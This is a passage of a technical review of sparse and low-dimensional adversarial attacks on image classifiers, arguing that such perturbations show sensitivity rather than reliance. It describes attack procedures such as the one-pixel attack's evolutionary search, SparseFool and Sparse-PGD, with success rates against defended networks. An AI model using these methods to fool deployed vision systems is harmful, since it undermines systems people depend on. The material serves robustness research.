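# Sparse and low-dimensional adversarial perturbations as evidence about what image classifiers rely on

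## What the perturbations are and what they could be evidence of

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, such as "whale" or "turtle". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose numerical parameters (weights) come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the first ones for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, recognised correctly, and made it label them "ostrich" through changes too faint for a person to notice. Later work found that changing a single pixel can be enough, and that adding the same faint pattern to every image can change the labels of most of them.

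A classifier's output can be very sensitive to a pixel that contributes nothing to its success on ordinary images. A perturbation that changes the output therefore does not by itself show reliance, meaning how much correct classification of ordinary images depends on the altered part. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) presents such perturbations as a way to learn "what features are used" when a network classifies an image. When does a successful perturbation justify a claim about reliance?

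### Images as points, labels as regions

A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, or a point in a 10,000-dimensional space. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale each of these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The network uses the numbers to compute a score, or logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest score. This divides the space of images into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two class scores are equal.

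The gradient of a score gives the rate at which the score rises as each input number rises. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) subtracts the gradient of the original class's score from the gradient of the rival class's score at a point on the boundary between the two classes. The result is the boundary normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. If the boundary is locally flat, moving an image in this direction is the shortest way to reach it.

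A perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and its size depends on the measure used. The ℓ0 size is the number of entries that differ from zero. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, while other studies count the values separately. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single entry, however many entries change. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

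The ℓ0 count also ignores the size of each change, so a change of one thousandth counts as much as a change from black to white. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, prefer graded measures borrowed from the study of wealth. One of them, the Hoyer measure, is 0 when every entry changes equally and 1 when only one entry changes. A perturbation can be nearly sparse by such a measure even if it changes every pixel.

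Sparsity and low dimensionality are different properties. A sparse perturbation changes only a few pixels, each possibly by a large amount. A low-dimensional perturbation is a combination of a few fixed patterns, each of which may cover the whole image. A universal perturbation is the extreme case because it uses a single pattern, and so has one dimension, but it can change every pixel and therefore have the largest possible ℓ0 count. Perturbations have both properties when the attacker fixes a few pixel positions in advance. In a greyscale image with 10,000 pixels, for example, all possible changes to the same five pixels form a five-dimensional subspace. If the attacker instead picks five new pixels for each image, every perturbation is still sparse, but together they can span all 10,000 dimensions.

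Sparse perturbations also fit poorly with the usual definition of an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes adversarial examples as pairs of inputs that look identical to the human eye. But a pixel that goes from black to white is often plainly visible, and the change is the largest possible in ℓ∞ norm. Such an image still counts as adversarial because a person would give it the original label.

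### A linear classifier with 10,000 weights

A two-class classifier can compute a single score by multiplying each pixel by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. It chooses class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative, so the boundary lies where the score is zero. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), every weight is 0.01, and the image's score, which is its margin, is 1. All the pixels are white, so they can be darkened.

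The straight-line distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the ℓ2 length of the list of weights. That length is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so the ℓ2 distance is 1. For the ℓ∞ distance, darken every pixel by the same amount ε. The score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε, and ε = 0.01 brings it to zero. That is about two and a half steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Now count pixels instead. Turning one white pixel fully black lowers the score by only 0.01, so it takes 100 of them to reach the boundary. (If the pixels were mid-grey, each could fall by only half as much and it would take 200.)

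A second classifier has one weight raised to 1.2, with the constant adjusted to keep the margin at 1. Darkening that one pixel by 0.83 reaches the boundary, and a little more crosses it. A third classifier has one weight of 1.2 and all the others at zero.

| Weights | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance | Pixels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| One at 1.2, the rest at 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.0099 | 1 |
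| One at 1.2, the rest at 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |

The number of pixels drops from 100 to 1 between the top two rows, while the ℓ∞ distance barely changes. The ℓ∞ distance grows more than eightyfold between the bottom two rows, but one pixel is still enough. The ℓ∞ distance depends on the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, while the pixel count depends on the few largest. Sparse and dense vulnerability are therefore different properties, and a network can have either one without the other.

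*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples mainly by the dense case of this arithmetic. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, a change of ε per input can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each input stays the same. This also explains why random noise is harmless. In the first classifier, changes of 0.01 with random signs mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of what is needed. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left 51% correctly classified, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 left none correctly classified.

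### Finding perturbations in a real network

Near any one image, the gradient of a nonlinear deep network plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, with respect to the image. It then uses only the sign of each entry to move every pixel by ε, in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, where the method is exact, the error rose from 1.6% to 99%. A human observer could not readily recognise the perturbation as related to 3s and 7s. Because FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, the perturbation does not show which pixels have larger weights.

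Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, moving the image back inside the allowed range around the original after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from up to 100,000 random starting points around a single image. The final losses were nearly the same, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. This makes a single perturbation hard to interpret as showing what the network uses, because the same image has many almost unrelated worst cases and the one the attack finds depends on where it starts.

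DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary instead of the highest loss. For a linear classifier, the shortest route to the boundary is a single step along the weight vector, and a formula gives its length. For a deep network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the network with its linear approximation at the current point, compute the distance to the approximate boundary of every rival class, step to the closest one, and repeat until the label changes. They then lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary. On GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, against 4.7% for FGSM at a strength that fooled the network on 90% of images. The procedure is greedy and might miss a shorter route, so a DeepFool distance is an upper bound on the true distance.

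Finding the smallest number of pixels that must change to alter a prediction (the smallest ℓ0 count) is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. The usual workaround is to minimise the sum of the absolute changes instead. Modas and colleagues report that a version of DeepFool adapted in this way reached a fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted class changes) of almost 100% on an ImageNet network while altering 0.037% of the pixels. But many of the altered values lay outside the range that an image can hold, and clipping them to that range reduced the fooling rate to 13%. The result of a sparse attack is therefore meaningful only if the attack respects the limits on pixel values, which dense attacks can mostly ignore.

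A perturbation made for one network often works on another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues made perturbations for an MNIST network with 200 units in each hidden layer and tested the perturbed images on a network with 100. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, while larger random noise caused no errors. Perturbations made for the smaller network caused only 6.6% errors on the larger one, so transfer was partial and asymmetric. In their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) distinguish transfer from universality, which means that a single perturbation works across images.

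### Adversarial training and saliency maps

At each step of adversarial training, an attack alters the training images to raise the loss, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on equal parts ordinary and FGSM-altered digits, which cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or higher. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD and reported more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. Any such figure applies to a stated set of allowed changes, in their case those within an ℓ∞ limit. The table above gives reason not to expect the same accuracy against a handful of large changes.

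A saliency map scores each pixel by its estimated influence on the prediction. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) score a pixel by the size of the gradient of the class score at that pixel, using the largest value across the three colour channels. They took a high score to mean that a small change to the pixel would affect the class score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. Their results gave this expectation some support. They used the maps to locate objects in an ImageNet competition and reached an error of 46.4% without training on object positions, while the winner, which did train on them, reached 29.9%. But a separate step based on colour had to extend the high-scoring areas to the rest of the object.

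Saliency maps and gradient attacks thus use closely related quantities. The map would be a uniform grey for the first linear classifier above and a single bright dot for the second. Even as a measure of influence, the gradient can fail, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) shows with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although setting the input back to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that the gradient can reliably detect whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes of a feature.

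### Sensitivity, reliance and "attending"

People often say that a network "attends to" certain pixels, which can mean at least three things. The first concerns transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks for images, whose attention layers mix information from different image patches according to computed weights. Perturbation studies do not measure those weights. The second is sensitivity, or how much the output changes when someone alters an input component. Goodfellow and colleagues use the word in this sense when they write that a linear model must "attend" to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger. The third is attribution, a feature's contribution to the output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) distinguishes sensitivity, which has units of output per unit of input,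 from attribution, which has units of output.

Reliance concerns a model's success on ordinary data. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines it as the model's average loss on scrambled data divided by its average loss on the original data. The scrambling swaps the values of one variable between randomly paired examples, so that the variable keeps its usual spread but no longer carries information about the correct answer. A ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance.

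The linear classifier with one heavy weight can be very sensitive to a pixel without relying on it. Suppose that the pixel with weight 1.2 sits in a margin that is white in every ordinary image. Darkening it flips the label, but swapping its value between ordinary images changes nothing, because the value is always the same, so the reliance ratio is exactly 1. With all weights at 0.01, no single pixel can flip the label, yet all of the classifier's correct predictions depend on those pixels together.

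*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that one gradient step flips the output of fully connected networks with random weights. These networks are vulnerable even though they have learned no predictive patterns to rely on. Perturbations that fool trained networks may still exploit something the networks learned, but we can't infer this from their vulnerability alone.

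Reliance is also hard to measure in images, because scrambling a single pixel would usually do little when its neighbours hold nearly the same information. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) therefore suppresses a whole kind of information at a time, for example by shuffling patches of the image to destroy shape, and records the change in accuracy. Convolutional networks lost more accuracy without shape than without texture, which suggested that they rely more on shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that a larger loss might only mean that the operation removed more information about the category. When they compared operations estimated to remove similar amounts of this information, the ranking reversed, and all five of their convolutional networks kept less accuracy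 under blurring, which removes texture, than under distortion of shape. Their estimates rest on hand-designed image features, so this result may not be final, but accuracy loss clearly can't be read as reliance without some correction of this kind.

Jiang and colleagues also distinguish reliance from cue preference, meaning which cue determines the network's output when two conflict, as in a picture with the shape of one animal and the texture of another. An adversarial perturbation looks more like a test of preference than of reliance. The attack leaves the object in place and adds a signal chosen to oppose it, and the network's output follows the added signal. This doesn't show how the network would perform if that signal were missing from ordinary pictures.

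### Rival readings of a changed label

Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in the space of images that random sampling would hardly ever find. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that later work undermined this view by finding that the examples fill dense regions. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed adversarial examples to linearity, arguing that networks behave so much like linear classifiers that many tiny changes add up. Under this explanation, a perturbation is mostly evidence about the sizes and signs of the network's weights.

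The strict form of the linear account has not held up well. Many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computes exactly where a straight line through the image space crosses from one linear piece to the next. It found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, and that the network is more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This refutes the strict claim that both points lie on the same piece. It is less damaging to the looser claim that the gradient points towards a wrong label, since that label's score can still rise steadily along a path that crosses many pieces, and FGSM does work.

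Neither geometric account shows how the perturbation relates to the data. The perturbation may introduce a non-robust feature, a pattern that predicts the label in ordinary images but that a small change can erase or reverse. In that case, it has altered something the network may well rely on. Or it may exploit an adversarial bug, a quirk of one trained network with no counterpart in the data, in which case its success is evidence only of sensitivity. The label changes in the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires another measurement, such as accuracy on ordinary images after the suspected pattern is removed.

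## Attack experiments: how few pixels change a prediction

Finding the smallest number of pixels that changes a prediction is NP-hard, so researchers estimate it by attacking the network. Some limit how many pixels the attack can change and report the share of images on which it succeeds. Others set no limit and report the median number of pixels needed to change the prediction. Both results depend on the quality of the search as well as on the network. Search methods have improved a great deal since 2017, and better ones have repeatedly succeeded against networks that had seemed to resist few-pixel changes.

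### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, set the budget at a single pixel. Their attack needs neither the network's weights nor its gradients. It submits altered images and reads the probability that the network gives to each class. The search method is differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations:

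1. Create 400 candidates. Each consists of five numbers, which are the horizontal and vertical position of a pixel and new red, green and blue values for it. The starting positions are random, and the colours come from a bell curve centred on the middle of the 0 to 255 scale.
2. Create 400 new candidates, or children, each by combining the numbers of three randomly chosen existing candidates.
3. Apply every change to the image and read the class probabilities. Each child competes with one existing candidate and replaces it if it does better. In a targeted attack, "better" means a higher probability for one chosen wrong class. If any wrong class will do, it can mean a lower probability for the right class.
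4. Repeat for up to 100 generations. Stop early if the chosen wrong class passes 50% or, in the untargeted ImageNet attack, if the right class falls below 5%.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), each with three colour values, for a total of 3,072. Changing one pixel therefore gives an ℓ0 count of 1 when counting pixels and up to 3 when counting colour values. The attack searches 1,024 three-dimensional slices of the input space, one for each pixel, that all pass through the original image. Within a slice, it can move as far as the colour range allows.

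Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks on two versions of CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images for which changing one pixel produced a wrong label.

| Test images and search | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10, evolution | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, random pixels | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |

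The Kaggle rates are two to three times as high as the original ones, and their average is the 68.36% in the paper's abstract. But the Kaggle collection, which comes from a machine-learning competition site, includes rotated, clipped and blurred copies, and some images that already contain a few random bad pixels. The Kaggle experiment also included images the networks had misclassified before any attack, while the experiment on the original set used only correctly classified ones. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on the original images made them harder to attack. The original figures of 22.60% to 35.20% are therefore the better estimate for clean images.

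Another difference between the experiments seems not to matter much. Su and colleagues ran nine targeted searches on each Kaggle image, one for each wrong class, and counted the image as fooled if any succeeded. Scoring the original images the same way gave success rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to those from a single untargeted search. However, the targeted searches on the original images were smaller, with 300 candidates and at most 50 generations, so a longer search might have fooled more images.

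The random search in the bottom row repeatedly changed a random pixel to a random colour. It fooled the all-convolutional network on almost half of the Kaggle images, so vulnerable pixels seem to be common there. It did much worse than evolution on VGG16, which suggests that such pixels are rarer in that network but can still be found. The paper gives both 100 repetitions and a budget of 80,000 evaluations, so it is unclear how many random attempts each image received. This makes it hard to estimate from the random success rates how many pixels are vulnerable.

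On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet with 150 images of 227 by 227 pixels. The attack succeeded on 16.04% of them, or about 24 images, with an average confidence of 22.91% in the wrong label. That can be the highest score among 1,000 classes, but it is far below the 54% to 60% on original CIFAR-10. The confidence was low partly because the attack on AlexNet only tried to lower the right class's probability. The attack also made no more attempts than on CIFAR-10, even though the images had about 50 times as many pixels, so a larger search could well have raised the success rate. However, AlexNet classified only 57.26% of ordinary images correctly, so a modern network might be harder to fool.

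The attack mostly succeeded between similar classes. It changed predictions from cat to dog much more easily than from cat to car, and for most pairs of classes it worked about equally often in both directions. This fits the idea that changing a single pixel moves an image across a decision boundary that was already close. Changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate on the all-convolutional network from 68.71% to 86.53% of Kaggle images.

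Su and colleagues also argue that their results weaken Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why networks are so sensitive, in which many tiny changes add up to a large one. If changing one pixel is enough, they reason, such accumulation may not be necessary. But their attack changed that pixel by an average of 123 to 145 steps per colour channel on the CIFAR-10 networks, about half of the full range. A network can be vulnerable both to one large change and to thousands of small ones, as the linear classifier with a single heavy weight showed, so the one-pixel attack does little to weaken the explanation of dense perturbations.

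### SparseFool

The one-pixel attack needed 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations per image on average, even when the images were small. SparseFool replaces most of this trial and error with a geometric method, which relies on earlier findings that decision boundaries are nearly flat close to ordinary images.

Modas and colleagues first run DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary and compute the boundary normal there. They then treat the boundary as a flat plane through that point and look for the smallest total absolute change (the ℓ1 size) that reaches the plane without leaving the valid pixel range. The algorithm changes the input entry with the largest weight in the normal by just enough to reach the plane. If that entry hits its limit first, such as maximum brightness, the algorithm leaves it there and moves on to the entry with the next-largest weight. On the linear classifier with one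 heavy weight, it would darken only the heavy pixel.

Real boundaries are flat only locally, so the new image may still have its old label. If it does, SparseFool runs DeepFool from the new image, draws a new plane and repeats. It can also aim some distance beyond the plane, which makes the attack faster and more likely to succeed but changes more pixels.

SparseFool fooled two CIFAR-10 networks on every test image by changing a median of 1.07% and 1.27% of the pixels, or about 11 and 13 out of 1,024. It also fooled four ImageNet networks on every test image, with medians between 0.14% and 0.29%. The median for VGG-16 was 0.18%, or about 90 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

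These counts are upper bounds, and some are loose. Modas and colleagues also ran the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search, with a growing budget, adding pixels until the label changed. On CIFAR-10 it needed only 0.15% to 0.2% of the pixels, or about two, which was fewer than SparseFool needed. They could test it on only 100 images because it took more than 100 seconds per image, while SparseFool took less than one. On MNIST the one-pixel attack needed more pixels than SparseFool (9.43% versus 1.66%), so neither method reliably finds the minimum.

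### Transfer between networks

Sparse perturbations made for one network should often fool another if they exploit patterns that any good classifier learns from the data. SparseFool's perturbations transferred between three ImageNet networks at rates of 8.2% to 28.2%. Modas and colleagues infer that the networks share some semantic information, but that the perturbations mostly depend on the individual network.

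Their own control experiment gives reason to doubt even the shared part. They set random colour values to 0 or 255, changing as many in each colour channel as SparseFool typically did, and recorded how often the label changed.

| Network under test | Random changes | Changes made for other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18.2% | 25.3% (from ResNet-101), 28.2% (from DenseNet-161) |
| ResNet-101 | 13.2% | 10.8% (from VGG-16), 17.5% (from DenseNet-161) |
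| DenseNet-161 | 14.5% | 8.2% (from VGG-16), 12.1% (from ResNet-101) |

In three of the six cases, the transferred perturbations fooled the classifier less often than random ones did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the random changes always used extreme values and SparseFool's may be milder. Still, a transfer rate of 10% is weak evidence of shared features when random changes work just as often.

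Low transfer is also inconclusive. SparseFool stops as soon as the first network's label changes, so its images often lie just past that network's boundary and may fall short of another's. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) reports higher transfer rates with a fixed budget of 20 pixels on CIFAR-10. Perturbations made for one of two standard networks, a VGG11 and a ResNet-18, fooled the other in 40% to 57% of cases. The paper reports no random control for this test, and 20 pixels is almost 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, so some of this success may again be due to general damage.

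### Better searches find fewer pixels

The ℓ0 count ignores the size of each change, so it has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count with a smooth approximation, in which an entry that changes by r contributes r²/(r² + 0.001). With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.5 contributes about 0.996, while a change of 0.01 contributes only about 0.09. The sum is close to the true count when all changes are either large or zero, and it has a useful gradient everywhere else.

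At each step, σ-zero changes the image to reduce this sum. While the network still gives the right label, the step also aims to reduce the right class's lead over its closest rival. The attack then resets to zero every change smaller than a threshold. This threshold rises while the network misclassifies the image, which makes the perturbation sparser, and falls when the network classifies it correctly. After 1,000 steps, the attack returns the sparsest successful perturbation it found.

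Cinà and colleagues count single colour values rather than pixels. On ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet network, their σ-zero attack changed a median of 5 of the roughly 150,000 colour values in an image, which could be as few as two pixels. With at most 50 values changed, it fooled the network on 95.9% of images. SparseFool's figure of about 90 pixels on VGG-16 is much larger, but it measures something slightly different. σ-zero tries to move the prediction away from the true label, so an image that the network already gets wrong counts as a success with zero changes. SparseFool always has to change the network's own prediction.

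This convention also explains the odd result that one adversarially trained ImageNet network had a median of 3 values, fewer than the standard network's 5. Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and every extra mistake lowers the median, so the lower median doesn't necessarily mean that the training made the network more sensitive to few-pixel changes.

A cleaner comparison keeps the network fixed and varies only the attack, so any difference comes from the quality of the search. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, SparseFool succeeded on 18.71% of images by changing at most 24 colour values, and σ-zero on 76.53%. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 perturbations, the median number of values changed fell from 52 with an earlier fast gradient attack to 32 with σ-zero.

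### How much accuracy remains

Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD limits the number of pixels that can change and searches for the most damaging perturbation within that limit. It splits the perturbation into a proposed new colour for every pixel and a mask that selects which pixels change. Each pixel has a score, and if the limit is 20 pixels, the mask selects the 20 with the highest scores. The attack uses gradients to improve both the colours and the scores. If the attack is failing and the mask has not changed for three steps in a row, it resets the scores to random values.

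One version of Sparse-PGD improves only the colours of the selected pixels, while another also improves those of unselected pixels in case the mask selects them later. Sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions and Sparse-RS, a random search that needs only the network's outputs. Each attack gets up to 10,000 steps, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail. Zhong and Liu count whole pixels rather than single colour values.

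The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Sparse-AutoAttack. The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 rows each use the most robust network of that kind among those tested. The bottom two rows use a separate network trained for each budget, so their ordinary accuracy varies slightly.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes | 84.6% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 6.7% |
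| Against ℓ2 changes | 91.8% | 43.8% | 25.5% | 14.1% |
| Against ℓ1 changes | 80.7% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 16.9% |
| Against an older few-pixel attack | 90.0–90.6% | 13.9% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 89.8–90.3% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

Changing ten pixels, less than 1% of the image, made the standard network fail almost completely. Training against other kinds of perturbation helped somewhat at 10 pixels, but most of the benefit was gone at 20. Modas and colleagues similarly found only a slight improvement when they trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ perturbations. The median number of pixels SparseFool had to change rose from about 13 (1.27% of the image) to about 25 (2.44%).

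The bottom row uses Sparse-PGD in TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against stable predictions. The attack runs for only 20 steps on each batch of training images because a full search would make training far too slow. Zhong and Liu also report large gains on bigger images, using plain adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, changing 200 pixels reduced a standard network's accuracy from 83.0% to 0.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.2%. On German traffic signs, changing 600 pixels reduced a standard network's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.3%, while the adversarially trained network kept 85.4%.

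### When a failed attack is only a weak attack

A successful attack proves that a vulnerable point exists, and anyone can check it by running the network on the altered image. When an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded, so every accuracy in the table above is an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under that budget.

A weak attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. With 20 pixels, the network trained against the older few-pixel attack kept 61.1% accuracy under that attack and 85.1% under SparseFool, but only 4.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack. The network had learned to resist the particular search used in its training.

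The networks trained with Sparse-PGD have a milder form of the same problem. At 20 pixels, the two versions of Sparse-PGD left the best CIFAR-10 network with 84.6% and 81.7% accuracy, but random search left it with 61.8%. Random search normally does worse than a gradient attack, so its advantage here suggests gradient masking, in which changes that work exist but the gradients no longer lead the attack towards them. Zhong and Liu note that random search was still finding new successes when it reached the limit of 10,000 steps.

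Their experiments with patches imply that the true accuracy is lower still. They attacked the same kinds of network with small solid squares instead of scattered pixels. Two 3-by-3 squares cover at most 18 pixels, so any such perturbation also fits within a budget of 20. Yet the squares reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.7%, while the search over any 20 pixels had left it at 61.7%. The gap is much larger on ImageNet-100, where two 10-by-10 squares, which cover at most 200 pixels, reduced accuracy to 10.0%, while the search over any 200 pixels had left it at 61.2%.

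A perfect search over all sets of 200 pixels would have found those squares. If the two experiments used the same networks, as their identical accuracy on ordinary images suggests, the true accuracy against 200 pixels is at most about 10%. In that case, most of the reported robustness on ImageNet-100 came from the search missing attacks that work. The CIFAR-10 result is more reliable, since the same two small squares reduced the standard network's accuracy to only 1.7%. Training against scattered pixels did help on CIFAR-10, though by less than the table suggests.

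### Vision transformers

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks. The main comparison by Cinà and colleagues includes one ImageNet model from earlier work on training robust vision transformers, and it was the hardest of their four to fool. It took a median of 23 changed colour values, against 3 to 13 for the others. In a separate test limited to 150 values, σ-zero succeeded on 85.8% of images for this model, against 97.1% to 100% for the rest. Two of the other three networks had also been made robust to ℓ∞ perturbations, so such robustness alone doesn't explain the difference. But the models also differ in training methods and ordinary accuracy, and one model isn't enough to tell whether the transformer design was responsible.

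Duhme and colleagues tested four transformers, but they limited the overall size of the perturbation rather than the number of pixels changed. They set the strength of each attack so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. Their results therefore describe the shape of perturbations that reduce accuracy by similar amounts, but don't establish how many changed pixels a transformer can withstand.

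Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, reviewed 32 studies published up to February 2026. They list the specific vulnerabilities of transformers as a priority for future research, and criticise the field for its narrow choice of datasets and overuse of toy benchmarks. Su, Modas, Cinà, Zhong and their co-authors did not test vision-language models, which take both images and text, so their success rates should not be assumed to apply to those models.

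### Valid colours that photographs rarely contain

All of the attacks above keep every colour value within the range that an image file can hold, but this still allows pixels that a photograph would hardly ever contain, such as a bright green one in the middle of dark fur. When a network mislabels such an image, the mistake may show only how the network behaves on images unlike its training data.

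Moderate changes to pixel values can be enough if the attack can choose which pixels to change, but few-pixel attacks generally gain a lot from larger changes. Modas and colleagues limited how far SparseFool could move each value and still fooled the network on all 100 ImageNet images they used. Tighter limits required changing more pixels, but raising the limit beyond about 25 steps on the 255-step scale hardly reduced the number. Zhong and Liu found that the size of the changes mattered more when the attack had to stay inside a circle of 208 pixels. A standard ImageNet-100 network kept 44.2% accuracy with changes of up to 8 steps and 8.8% with changes of up to 64.

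The one-pixel attack selects the best of thousands of attempts on each image, so its success rate measures the worst case for each image, not the usual effect of changing a pixel. A success shows that the classifier is sensitive to a particular colour at a particular position in that image. Modas and colleagues often found the changed pixels near the heads of animals, but position alone can't identify the features that the network relies on.

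Training against sparse attacks offers a little more evidence about what classifiers rely on. The best CIFAR-10 network trained with Sparse-PGD kept 89.8% accuracy on ordinary images, only about four points less than the standard network, while its accuracy against two small squares rose from 1.7% to 46.7%. Extreme sensitivity to a few pixels is evidently not needed for most of the accuracy on ordinary images. The standard network may still have depended on fragile patterns, and the retrained network may have learned to use other patterns instead.

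## Comparisons of the changed pixels with objects and saliency maps

Some overlap between the changed pixels and the object, or the bright parts of a saliency map, would appear whatever the network relied on, because many attacks choose pixels with the same gradients that produce the map, and many photographs have the object in the middle. Several papers that introduce attacks claim, based on this overlap, that their perturbations show which parts of an image matter to the network.

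### Attacks that choose pixels by gradient

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, changes the input entries with the highest values in a saliency map for a chosen target class, so the changed entries overlap with that map by design. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula. For each entry, let a be the rate at which the target's score rises as the entry rises, and b the sum of the same rates for all other classes. The entry's saliency is a × |b| if a is positive and b is negative, and zero otherwise. An entry with a = 2 and b = −3 has a saliency of 6, while an entry with a = 5 and b = 1 has a saliency of 0 because raising it would also raise the other classes' combined score.

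The overlap between JSMA's changes and its own map gives no information about the network. Other gradient attacks have the same problem to a lesser degree. SparseFool, for example, picks entries by their weight in the boundary normal, which is also computed from gradients. The changes made by such an attack can closely match a gradient map even at pixels the classifier does not rely on, such as the heavily weighted margin pixel in the linear example.

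The one-pixel attack is different because it uses only the network's output probabilities. If the pixels it changes fall on the bright parts of a gradient map, which the search did not use, this is independent evidence that the map measures sensitivity, but not that the network relies on those pixels.

### Moving a successful one-pixel change

In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) traced how a one-pixel change spreads through a network. They ran the original and altered images through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and calculated the difference between the two outputs at each convolutional layer. Their "propagation map" for a layer shows the largest difference at each position. In one successful attack, the change began as a small spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

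Failed attacks sometimes spread as strongly as successful ones. One failed attack reduced the network's confidence in the right class from 99% to 52%, while another with a similar spread reduced it only from 100% to 99%. Vargas and Su also averaged the maps over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks, and the size of the differences did not distinguish the two groups. The successful attacks mainly stood out by being closer to the centre of the image. The spread of a change is therefore a poor predictor of whether the label will change, presumably because the label depends on which class scores rise and fall rather than on how much of a layer the change disturbs.

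Vargas and Su then tested how much the exact position of the changed pixel matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and, for each successful attack, made the same change once at a random neighbouring pixel and once at a random pixel anywhere in the image.

| Test | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the original attack succeeded | 59% | 33% |
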